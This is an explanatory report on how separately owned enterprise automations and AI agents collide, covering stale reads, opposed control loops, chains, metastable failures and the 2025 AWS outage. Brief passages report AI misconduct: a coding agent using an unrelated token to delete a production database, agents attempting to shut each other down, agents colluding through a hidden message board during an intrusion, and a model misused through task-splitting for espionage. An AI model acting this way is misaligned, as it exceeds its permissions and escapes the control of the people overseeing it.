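# Cross-function failures in enterprise multi-agent systems: how separately owned agents and automations collide, and how to detect it

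## What a cross-function collision is and why no owner sees it

A cross-function collision is a failure in which automated processes from different departments of one company act on the same server, account or table, and their combined actions cause damage even though each process does what its department set it up to do. The best-documented cases involve clean-up scripts, schedulers and scaling systems. Companies are now adding AI agents, which are harder to predict because they choose their own steps.

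In an invented example of a cross-function collision, a security team suspects that an intruder has got into one of the company's servers. The team's response script cuts the server off from the network but leaves it switched on so that an investigator can examine it later. Without network traffic, the server is almost idle. The finance department's cost agent checks every night for servers that have been idle for fourteen days, and on the fifteenth night it deletes this one and records the monthly saving. A week later, the investigator finds that the server is gone. Neither the script nor the agent malfunctioned, but the script left the server idle by isolating it, so the agent deleted it.

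An *agent* here is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses nearly the same definition and excludes anything without this loop, so a script that asks a language model one question and files the answer is not an agent. An *automation* is any process that acts without a person approving each step, such as a script, a scheduler, an autoscaler (a program that adds and removes servers as demand changes) or an agent. A *function* is a part of a company with its own goals and managers, such as operations, security, data or finance. The *owner* of an automation is the team that configures it and is responsible for what it does. A *shared resource* is anything that more than one automation reads or changes, such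 as a server, a credential, a table, a queue or a budget. A *collision* is a failure caused by the combined actions of two or more automations, each of which did what its owner intended.

An automation behaves as intended when it correctly applies the rule its owner set, even if the owner would not want the result. Finance intended the rule "delete servers that have stood idle for fourteen days", and the agent applied it correctly to the information it had, although Finance did not intend to destroy evidence. If intention had to cover every consequence, no failure would count as a collision, because no owner wants one. A workable test is to show an owner only the inputs, instructions and actions of its own automation and ask whether anything looks wrong.

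The loss is hard to blame simply on a bad rule from finance, because checking for evidence before the loss would have required knowledge of a security practice that nothing in finance's work brought up. Still, the line between a collision and one team's error is not sharp. If the security team had put a "do not delete" label on the server and the cost agent had ignored it, the loss would be better described as finance's error.

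### Why each owner's view looks normal

Companies tend to divide their monitoring by team. In the invented case, finance has a dashboard of spending and deletions, security has one of alerts and open investigations, and nobody has a dashboard that shows both. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the network company Cisco, points out that the usual measurements (processor use, memory use, response time, error rate) reveal a breakdown inside one system, but engineers did not design them to reveal a failure that several healthy systems produce together. Cisco sells monitoring tools, so Vaccaro has an interest in the conclusion, but his observation about the measurements holds regardless. The deleted server is even harder to notice. Neither an isolated machine nor a deleted one sends readings, so security's dashboard may look the same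 on the morning after the deletion as it did the evening before.

Many companies also lack a list of what is running. IBM's *AIエージェントの乱立*, a Japanese-language page on the uncontrolled spread of agents, reports that 18 percent of organisations keep a complete and current inventory of their agents. It also cites a 2026 Salesforce finding that the average organisation uses at least twelve agents, more than half of which work in isolation. Both companies sell software to this market, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

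Owners also judge an automation by its own task. The cost agent is judged by money saved, so a server full of evidence counts the same as a forgotten test machine, and a reviewer would rate the fifteenth night a success. Vijoy Pandey, who runs Cisco's incubation arm Outshift, gives a hypothetical example of the same problem in VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article that Outshift sponsored. Sales, engineering, product, finance and legal agents work on one business deal, and each optimises for what its own function rewards. Pandey adds that giving them all the company's full institutional knowledge does not fix this, because each still pursues the goals of its role. If that is right, a shared dashboard would help people notice a collision but would do less to stop the agents from causing one.

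Finally, the harm turns up in somebody else's work, often late. The investigator finds the server gone a week after the event, and would probably guess first that the intruder had come back to remove traces. Finance hears nothing until someone asks. Vaccaro describes an invented case in which a performance agent doubles a database's capacity, a cost agent starts merging database instances that look surplus, and a routing agent sends more traffic through them. The database fails two minutes later, no agent's log contains an error, and engineers need three days to reconstruct the sequence. Such a sequence would be hard to reconstruct in practice too, because an ordinary log entry records what one automation did and seldom what the others were doing to the same database at that moment.

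These collisions happen even though the company has authority over every agent involved. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for the setting in which one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them without asking anybody, and a company's internal automations fit that description. It is the easiest of their three settings to control; in the other two, agents of different organisations meet under agreed rules or on the open internet. But the authority is held at the top of the company, while people further down configure the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report by the same group (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), observes that business units automate their own work independently although the work is connected. For example, a personnel agent that processes a new employee depends on IT agents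 to grant access and finance agents to set up pay.

### Single-agent errors, bad handoffs and attacks

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment, took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, without anyone asking for a deletion. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

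This was an error by a single agent. The nearest thing to a second automation was Railway's API. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API ran the authenticated request just as it would have run one from a deployment script. But the agent had already departed from what its owner wanted, so someone reading only that agent's record could find the fault. In a collision, the same reader would see a correct action and have no reason to investigate further.

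A bad handoff happens inside a team of agents designed to work together. For example, one agent reads a customer's complaint and passes a summary to the next, but leaves out the order number. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues classifies such cases as inter-agent communication failures, which include misreadings, lost information, and conversations that repeat themselves until the task stalls. The team has one owner and one task, and the faulty message appears in the transcript. The security script and the cost agent, however, never exchanged a message and interacted only through the server. Better messaging between agents would fix the handoff, but it doesn't help when the owners of two processes don't know that the processes are connected.

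An attack can closely resemble a collision, because an attacker may make each step look harmless. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to break an espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Unlike a collision, though, an attack involves someone who intends the combined result. The company must therefore respond to a collision differently, since there is no attacker to shut out and both automations will run again under the same rules.

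### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most developed classification of failures among several AI systems. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Having the same goal means ranking all outcomes identically, so two agents that each want the only prize do not qualify. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ, but are not wholly opposed, end up with an outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when the pricing programs of rival shops keep prices high together.

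The deleted server is a conflict in this technical sense, even though nobody argued. Security could have copied the disk at its own expense, and finance could then have deleted the server on the same night. Security would have been much better off and finance no worse off, so the actual outcome lies off the frontier. To the chief executive, the same event looks like miscoordination, because both teams serve one employer, who wants both the evidence and the lower bill. The label depends on whose goals one counts, and it affects the remedy. Miscoordination calls for information and conventions, just as drivers need to know which side of the road to use. Conflict may also require a decision about which team's goal takes priority.

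Of the three categories, collusion is the least like a cross-function collision, which requires no cooperation. Anderson's example is a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated through a hidden message board while they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But reducing one category can make another more likely. Anderson argues that training agents to defer to other agents makes large-scale collusion more likely, while training them to hold to their own goals invites conflict. Anderson cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents different goals in a shared codebase and they tried to shut each other down.

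Hammond and colleagues wrote their classification with advanced AI agents in mind. A nightly clean-up script has no goal in their sense; it follows a rule, and the goal belongs to the team that wrote the rule. The classification still fits conventional automation fairly well if we read "the agents' goals" as "the owners' goals".

### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." This is because teams test each agent on its own. Suppose that finance tested its cost agent on a year of server records before letting it delete anything. In those records, nobody needed the servers that had been idle for fourteen days, so the agent passed. Then the security team introduced its isolation script, which leaves servers idle while they are still badly needed. The agent has not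 changed, but the test no longer reflects the company's servers. Testing the script alone would not have exposed the problem either, because the script does no harm to the server. Every automation relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and any other automation that can change those surroundings can make the assumptions false.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of automations. With *n* automations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Salesforce's figure of twelve agents for the average organisation gives 66 pairs, and thirty automations give 435. These counts leave out groups of three and the order of events. Most pairs are harmless because they touch nothing in common, but somebody still has to know which pairs do.

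Hammond and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each rule was sound on its own, but in simulated traffic the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers chose two rules that clash, so the experiment doesn't measure how often clashes occur. It shows that agents that each behave correctly can still reliably fail together, and that training each one more thoroughly in its own rule can make failure more likely.

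Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents may together cause disastrous outcomes even when each faithfully serves its owner and their goals are almost alike. Anderson cites a related result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction from people even when each agent in it does.

Some guarantees do combine in a known way. Differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much a system reveals about any one person, weakens when several systems handle the same people's data, and Hammond and colleagues note that this loss is well studied. No comparable calculation exists for a guarantee such as "does not destroy something another team needs". The safety of the whole system therefore needs a separate argument, because test reports on the individual parts cannot establish it.

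### What kinds of evidence exist

The documented incidents come mostly from engineers' published accounts of outages, and the best of them, including several cloud outages in 2025, involve conventional automation. Most AI agent failures reported in the press are of a different kind. PocketOS was a single-agent error, and so, apparently, was a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. In *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Landymore cites *Financial Times* reporting in which unnamed sources said that an in-house coding agent had deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon called the disruption a user error involving access rights. The incidents that Anderson discusses are attacks or collusion.

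Controlled experiments can show what agents do when their tasks clash, but the experimenters arrange the clash, so the results don't measure how often clashes happen in real companies. Invented illustrations, such as the deleted server, Vaccaro's database and Pandey's business deal, explain how a collision can happen but don't show how common such collisions are.

The trade press also expects agents to collide. In *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026), the security chief of the software company Netskope asks what will happen when six agents respond to one security incident at the same time. TechTarget's *Enterprise AI is becoming a coordination problem* warns that separately adopted systems may automate the same process or produce conflicting results. Both forecasts are plausible. Few collisions between agents have been published, but this is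 weak evidence against the forecasts, because companies seldom publish their internal failures, and engineers who find nothing wrong in the logs may well record a collision as a lost server or a storage fault.

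## Five ways in which correct actions combine into a failure

Automations that each do what their owners intended can collide in at least five ways. One automation may act on outdated information, or two control loops may push the same quantity in opposite directions. One automation may break an assumption that another relies on. Several may together use up a shared resource, or the output of one may trigger the next in a chain. A single incident can involve more than one of these. Much of the theory comes from research on databases and operating systems, where engineers faced the same problems long before companies had AI agents.

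### Bernstein's conditions

Many pairs of automations cannot collide, and a rule that goes back to Bernstein's *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing* (1966) identifies pairs that need no further attention. The rule uses each automation's *read set*, the resources it consults before acting, and its *write set*, the resources it changes. For example, a program that computes x = u + v and then y = x × w has the read set {u, v, x, w} and the write set {x, y} (Temple University, *CIS 4307* lecture notes).

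Two processes P and Q cannot interfere if all of these conditions hold:

- P writes nothing that Q reads.
- Q writes nothing that P reads.
- P and Q write nothing in common.

If the conditions hold, the result is the same whatever the order or timing of the processes' steps. If a condition fails, there may be a *race condition*, a fault in which the outcome depends on an order that nothing enforces. A failed condition doesn't always lead to harm, since two processes may, for example, write the same value. Temple University calls the conditions "informative but too demanding", because useful processes often have to work on the same data.

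The result also depends on how well someone drew up the lists. In the invented case of the deleted server, the security script changes the server's network connection and the cost agent reads its processor use. The two sets don't overlap on paper, so the pair passes. They overlap only if someone knows that cutting the network makes the processor idle and adds processor use to the script's write set.

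### Acting on stale information

An automation acts on stale information when another process changes a resource after the automation reads it but before the automation acts. *Position* (2026), a paper on groups of language-model agents, calls this failure *write-after-read*. In one of its examples, an agent reads a plan, a second agent corrects it, and the first carries out the uncorrected version.

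The simplest form of damage is a lost update. In Temple University's example, an account holds $1,000, and one process deposits $100 while another deposits $1,000. Both read the original balance. The second process stores $2,000, and then the first overwrites it with $1,100. The account should hold $2,100. A database can catch this fairly easily because both processes wrote to the same place.

Write skew is harder to catch because the processes write to different places. Suppose a service runs as two identical copies, or replicas, and at least one must always be running. A condition like this, which must always hold across the whole system, is called an *invariant*. An operations agent plans to take replica A down for an update, and a cost agent plans to remove replica B to save money.

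1. The operations agent counts two replicas and concludes that it can safely remove one.
2. The cost agent also counts two replicas and reaches the same conclusion.
3. The operations agent removes A.
4. The cost agent removes B.

No replica is left, although both agents checked the invariant and it held when they checked.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson et al., 1995) defined write skew. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh, 2012) gives an example that matches the replicas exactly. Two items, x and y, both start at 1, and the invariant is x + y > 0. Two transactions (groups of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit) each read both items. One then lowers x and the other lowers y, so both items end at 0.

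Many databases would allow this. Under snapshot isolation, which is common, each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. Before accepting the result, the database checks whether another transaction has since changed any item that this one also changed. Here one write set is {x} and the other is {y}, so they don't overlap and the database accepts both transactions. The pair still violates Bernstein's conditions, because each transaction reads an item that the other writes.

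Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh prove that comparing reads with writes is enough to guarantee *serializability*, meaning that the outcome is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Had the two agents run one at a time, the later one would have counted a single replica and stopped.

Engineers still accept the risk of write skew to gain speed. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on an Amazon database, explains that the designers chose to reject transactions only when their writes overlap, because reads are much more common and checking them would cause more rejections. Customers can avoid write skew by designing tables so that two transactions that would together break a business rule must write to the same place. For the replicas, that place could be a single counter that every removal must also change.

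Write skew can occur even when processes only add data. Berenson and colleagues describe a task list limited to eight hours in total. Two processes each find seven hours on the list and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine hours. Purchasing agents from two departments could overspend a shared budget in the same way.

Agents built on language models are more likely than scripts to act on stale information because they take longer to act. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), an agent spends seconds to minutes generating its response between reading and writing. The data it has read is not locked during that time, and rechecking it takes a lot of extra work. Suppose that other processes change a resource at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. The chance of a change within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10). For a script that acts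 a hundredth of a second after reading, the chance is about 1 in 60,000, but for an agent that takes a minute it is nearly 1 in 10.

Giving each agent a separate set of resources to change would prevent lost updates, but not write skew. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that dividing resources this way requires knowing each agent's write set in advance, which is often impossible because an agent works out its plan as it goes. A database can refuse a conflicting transaction, but if an operations agent and a cost agent send commands to a cloud provider through separate tools, there may be no system that compares what they read and wrote.

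When agents act on stale information, each agent's log shows a successful check followed by a permitted action. The fault is visible only when the logs are combined in time order, which shows that both counts came before both removals. This evidence is lost if the logs record only actions, and not what each agent read and when. Timing of this kind was central to the 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division, where a delayed system overwrote a newer configuration with an older one, according to SiliconANGLE.

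### Opposed control loops

A *control loop* is a process that repeatedly compares a measured state with a target and acts to close the gap. Two control loops are opposed when each one corrects the state that the other's correction produces.

Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000 requests a second and runs on servers that can each handle 100. A performance agent doubles the number of servers when they are more than 60 percent busy, and a cost agent halves it when they are less than 40 percent busy. Sixteen servers can handle 1,600 requests a second, so they are 62.5 percent busy.

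| Step | Servers | Use | Agent that acts | New number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 62.5% | Performance | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 31.25% | Cost | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 62.5% | Performance | 32 |
| 4 | 32 | 31.25% | Cost | 16 |

The number of servers swings between 16 and 32 for as long as the load stays the same. Any number from 17 to 25 would satisfy both agents, but they never reach that range because their steps are too large.

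The condition for coming to rest follows from the thresholds and the step. Call the upper threshold U, the lower threshold D and the step factor k, which is 2 here. The performance agent acts when use is above U, and its action divides use by k. The new level is therefore above U/k. If U/k is at least D, the cost agent has no reason to reverse the change. In the other direction, the cost agent acts when use is below D and raises it to a level below kD, which stays under the upper threshold if kD is at most U. Both directions give the same condition:

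U ≥ k × D

With the original settings, k × D is 80 percent, which is more than 60 percent, so the condition fails. Any use strictly between 60 and 80 percent starts a swing. With 16 servers, that is a load between 960 and 1,280 requests a second. At 1,300 requests, the performance agent doubles the number of servers, use falls to about 41 percent, and both agents stop. A load test at 1,300 would therefore not reveal the swing that occurs at 1,000.

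A lower threshold of 25 percent satisfies the condition, because 2 × 25 = 50 is less than 60. The 32 servers are 31.25 percent busy, so the cost agent removes none until the load falls below 800. The company then pays for 32 servers when 17 would be enough to keep use below 60 percent. Smaller steps would require fewer servers. If both agents changed the number of servers by a factor of 1.5, the original thresholds would just satisfy the condition, since 1.5 × 40 = 60, and 16 servers would become 24 and stay there. The calculation assumes that new servers start immediately and that the measurements are current. Delays can cause swings even with safe thresholds.

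Operations chose 60 percent to protect response times and finance chose 40 percent to avoid waste, but neither team sees both thresholds. Each is reasonable, and inspecting one alone cannot reveal the problem. A single autoscaler can avoid it because it holds both rules. Microsoft's *Flapping in Autoscale* describes a service with one server that is 56 percent busy. Adding a second server brings use down to 28 percent, which triggers a rule to remove a server. The autoscaler calculates that removal would bring use back to 56 percent and trigger another addition, so it postpones the removal.

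An agent that can notice its change has been reversed might still make the wrong choice. Vaccaro argues in SiliconANGLE that an agent cannot reliably tell whether another agent's action was a mistake or deliberate. The agent should correct a mistake, but reversing a deliberate action starts a conflict between the two agents.

Control loops can also destabilise each other when their goals do not conflict. Ford (2012), in *Icebergs in the Clouds*, imagines an application company that moves traffic every minute to the less busy of two rented servers. Every minute, the hosting company also speeds up busy processors and slows down idle ones to save power. When one server is slightly too busy, the application company moves traffic away while the hosting company speeds the server up, and the two corrections together overshoot. Each loop then responds more strongly to the larger imbalance, until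 all the traffic jumps back and forth and half the capacity is wasted. Ford calls the example "perhaps contrived" and the paper speculative.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an internal incident report from a large commercial gaming platform. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it regular signals, called heartbeats. If a server missed a heartbeat, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became so overloaded that they missed heartbeats, and the manager put them to sleep too. Sleep took effect faster than waking, so the old servers were gone before the new ones were ready, and the new ones became overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.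 The manager and the servers belonged to one system, so the case confirms the mechanism but isn't an example of departments colliding.

When two control loops oppose each other, the same number alternates regularly between the same values as two automations take turns changing it. Each automation's log contains only successful actions in one direction. Averages can also hide the pattern. If the invented service spends equal time at 16 and 32 servers, its average use is about 47 percent, which is between the two thresholds.

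### Breaking an assumption that another process relies on

The gaming platform's cluster manager treated silent servers as crashed. This assumption was sound until the remaining servers became overloaded, and the manager's own sleep commands then made it less and less reliable. Similarly, one department's automation can invalidate an assumption behind another department's rule without either department knowing.

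Finance's rule for deleting idle servers was sound until security's script began to leave needed servers idle. The cost agent kept applying the rule and deleted a server that was still needed. This differs from acting on stale information, because the agent's information was accurate and current. Measuring the server again a second before the deletion would have given the same reading. Checking for idleness more often would not help, because an idle server was no longer necessarily an unneeded one.

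Farahbakhsh and colleagues formally state this dependence on other processes for self-correcting systems. Such a system is guaranteed to reach a good state only if its environment, which includes other automations, behaves in certain ways.

Fixed limits also rest on assumptions. In the 2025 Cloudflare outage, according to SiliconANGLE, a permissions change led one system to produce a valid file that exceeded another system's size limit.

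The automation that does the damage logs a routine action on accurate data. The other team's change may be weeks older, so investigators who search only the minutes before the failure will probably miss it. A better clue is a shift in what an automation usually does, such as a clean-up agent starting to delete a kind of server it had never deleted before. Investigators can then look for changes made elsewhere in the company around the time the shift began.

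### Exhausting a shared resource

Automations that each stay within their own allowance can together exhaust a shared resource, such as money, disk space, database connections or the number of requests that a supplier accepts per minute.

Suppose a company's database accepts 500 connections at a time and five departments may each open up to 150. The allowances add up to 750, but each department normally uses about 60, so only about 300 connections are in use and nobody notices the mismatch. On the last day of the quarter, all five run their reports and each tries to open 110. The total is 550, so the database refuses 50 of them, although no department has exceeded its allowance.

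Exhaustion can hurt departments other than the heaviest users. Once the connections run out, the database rejects new requests, even from a security agent that needs a single connection to check a suspicious login. Unlike the other mechanisms, exhaustion produces error messages, but they often appear in the log of a process that contributed little to the problem. Its typical signs are a usage chart that stays flat at the maximum and errors that begin in several unrelated teams within the same minute.

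Allowances that add up to no more than 500 would prevent the refusals but leave capacity unused on most days. Companies also take larger risks for efficiency. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90 percent of the traffic, the service can accept 3,000 requests a second. But if an automation empties the cache, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can handle.

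Teams may not know that they depend on the same resource. In another of Ford's hypothetical cases, an application keeps copies of its data with two storage companies so that the data stays available if one company fails. Both companies use the same network provider, so one fault there makes both copies unreachable. Commercial secrecy hides the shared provider in this case. Within a single company, a shared dependency may go unnoticed because nobody has listed the resources each team uses.

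### Chains in which one output triggers the next

In a chain, the output of one automation becomes the input or trigger of the next, so a small event can cause damage several steps away. The automations at the two ends may share no resources, and their owners may never have heard of each other.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a documented case that began when an air-conditioning system failed.

1. The temperature rose and a server's processor overheated.
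2. A thermal manager put the server to sleep to protect it.
3. A load balancer took the sleeping server for an idle one and sent it more work.
4. The extra work kept the server too hot, and the cycle started again.

The thermal manager and the load balancer both worked as designed. The load balancer also relied on a broken assumption, that inactivity meant spare capacity. Temperature linked the two, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that software designers rarely include it in their models.

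A chain of automated actions that leads back to its starting point can grow. In a hypothetical example, an operations agent opens one ticket for every two alerts it receives. A support agent runs four diagnostic checks for each ticket, and one check in five raises a new alert. Each alert therefore directly causes an average of ½ × 4 × ⅕ = 0.4 new alerts. This chain dies out after an average total of 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 alerts, including the original.

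Suppose the data team makes the checks more sensitive, so that three in five raise an alert. The product rises to 1.2 and the series no longer dies out. After fifty rounds, one original alert has led to about 9,000 alerts in that round alone. This growth occurs when the product of three settings exceeds 1, and a different team controls each setting. The data team might reasonably see its change as an improvement, because the checks now catch more faults.

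Published accounts sometimes mix chains with ordinary faults. SiliconANGLE describes an incident at Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network service, in which an automated system correctly blocked faulty data and the clean-up then triggered a dormant bug in a third component. The order of events mattered, but the incident also involved faulty data and a bug, so it was not purely a collision of correct actions.

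Investigators can trace a chain back one step at a time if each automation records what triggered it. When logs record only the actions, the chain looks like unrelated events on different systems, perhaps with similar delays between them. Vaccaro adds that the conditions that led to the early steps may be gone before anyone investigates.

### Metastable failures

The capacity swing stops as soon as the load leaves the affected range, but some failures continue after their trigger has gone. A temporary trigger can push a system into overload, and a sustaining effect can then keep it there, so that the system stays busy but does very little useful work. Huang and colleagues call this a *metastable failure*, a term they adopt from earlier work by Bronson and colleagues.

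A service in a stable state has enough spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In a vulnerable state it runs well under high load, but a large enough trigger can cause a metastable failure. The database behind the cache is in a vulnerable state whenever traffic is well above the 300 requests a second it can answer alone. Operators choose to run this way because it costs less.

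Repeated requests are the usual example of a sustaining effect. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that answers requests in order of arrival. It can answer 35 per time step and normally receives 30. A client program repeats any request that is still unanswered after four steps, and the server falls behind once there are more than five repeats per step. After a short surge in traffic, the simulated server recovered. After a longer one, it spent its time on repeats of requests it had already answered, so new requests waited longer and the client sent still more repeats. The backlog kept growing even though new traffic had returned to 30 requests per step. Both rules are sensible on their own, since repeating a request is a normal response to a lost message and answering in order of arrival is a normal way to run a queue.

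Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern. Their paper lists 21 metastable failures (22 according to its abstract) at organisations including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Spotify. They concluded that metastable failures had caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud division in a decade. Engineers' errors, including faulty configurations and undiscovered bugs, triggered about 45 percent of the cases, and surges in load played a part in about 35 percent. Nearly half had more than one trigger. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, more than three days. In over 55 percent of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by refusing requests, before the system recovered.

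These percentages describe a small sample of outages serious enough for a public report. The researchers had to judge from incomplete accounts whether a sustaining effect was present, and they mark several cases as only plausible. They also do not sort the failures by who owned the components, so we cannot tell from the study how many crossed departmental lines. Many cases began with an error, so the sustaining effect, not the whole incident, resembles a collision of correct actions.

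Huang and colleagues used inside information to describe another case, at Twitter, where a test with unusually high traffic filled a service's queue. The longer queue took up more memory, which increased the work of the program's automatic memory clean-up, slowing the service and lengthening the queue further. The share of successful requests was still falling when engineers had cut traffic to more than 20 percent below its level shortly before the peak. It stopped falling only after they had cut enough traffic, and it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service. Such incidents recurred many times. Depending on what they noticed first, engineers improved slow supporting services, adjusted memory settings or added servers. These measures made the service less vulnerable, but a larger trigger could still make it fail.

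Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, within their model, a metastable failure can occur only if there is a cycle of components in which each one's stabilising action can disturb the next. Such a cycle does not always lead to failure, because the components may still settle if their stabilising actions take effect before the disturbances do. At the gaming platform, the order was wrong because sleep commands took effect before the replacement servers were awake. Engineers can look for such cycles, but they can find them only if they know what each component affects. In the air-conditioning case, a diagram of the software alone would have left out temperature and shown no cycle.

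## Operations: when infrastructure automations undo each other's work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its northern Virginia region had an outage of more than fourteen hours. The outage began with a race condition inside one service, then spread as automations in other services reacted to the damage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is detailed enough to show what each automation did and what information it had. Times are in Pacific Daylight Time.

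### How DynamoDB lost its address

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and receives the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in a region and their capacity changes often, so software keeps the directory up to date.

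That software has two parts. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan for how much traffic each one should receive. The DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate zones of the region so updates continue if one copy fails.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the design in a talk, which Kazuya provides as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. All three Enactors do the same work from the same plans. DynamoDB has several public names, called endpoints. A lock on each endpoint lets only one Enactor change it at a time, while the others wait and retry. The lock doesn't ensure that the Enactor holding it has the newest plan. Each Enactor relied on a single check for that before it started work.

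Shortly before 11:48 p.m., events took this course:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began updating the endpoints. Unusual delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
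5. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

The deletion removed every address for the main endpoint. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

Each step was reasonable given the information the process had. The first Enactor had checked its plan, but the result was out of date by the time it mattered. The second was applying the newest plan. The clean-up selected plans by age, which was normally safe because an Enactor finished its work long before its plan was old enough to be selected. According to Surfing Complexity (2025), Lorin Hochstein's blog on software failures, the clean-up existed to stop old plans from using up all the records that Route 53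 allowed. Hochstein counts it among five mechanisms that engineers had added to make the system more reliable but that contributed to the failure, along with the multiple Enactors, the locks, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an earlier plan.

Howard showed that a DNS lookup of the empty record returned a successful response with zero answers, not an error, and he said that Route 53 behaved normally throughout. At 12:38 a.m., fifty minutes after the outage began, engineers identified the DNS records as its source. Surfing Complexity reports that they spent fifteen minutes going through alerts to find the one that pointed to the cause. The order of events was hard to see in the logs, and the plans had long random identifiers that people found hard to work with. By 2:25 a.m. engineers had restored the records, and customers could reconnect over the next fifteen minutes.

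AWS engineers later built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that a program can search for dangerous sequences of events. The model showed that later changes to the original design had introduced the race condition. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* points out that AWS's summary does not explain why the first Enactor slowed down.

### Expired leases at EC2

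EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) manages the physical machines they run on. It holds a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 p.m., and the leases gradually expired.

Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 does not start new ones on a machine without a lease, because DWFM cannot reliably track what is happening on that machine. Customers who requested new servers received an insufficient-capacity error, although the physical machines had not failed.

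When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., DWFM began to re-establish the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. Retrying a failed lease is normally correct, but here the retries kept DWFM overloaded after the original fault had ended, which makes this a metastable failure. AWS had no established recovery procedure for it. After trying several measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the DWFM hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

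A new virtual server also needs network settings, which a separate system, Network Manager, distributes. The settings that had been waiting for DWFM reached Network Manager as a large backlog, and by 6:21 a.m. it was distributing them late. Network Manager was processing valid changes and EC2 was correctly starting servers on machines with leases, but customers received new servers that could not yet communicate. Network settings did not arrive at normal speed again until 10:36 a.m.

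### Health checks that removed working capacity

A system in AWS's Network Load Balancer service (NLB) regularly tests the load balancers' own machines, called nodes, and the servers behind them. It withdraws anything that fails and restores it when it passes. On the morning of 20 October, this system brought new EC2 servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some tests then failed even though the nodes and servers were healthy. A failed test does not show whether a server is broken or merely unreachable, but withdrawing it is usually right either way, because customers' requests to it would fail.

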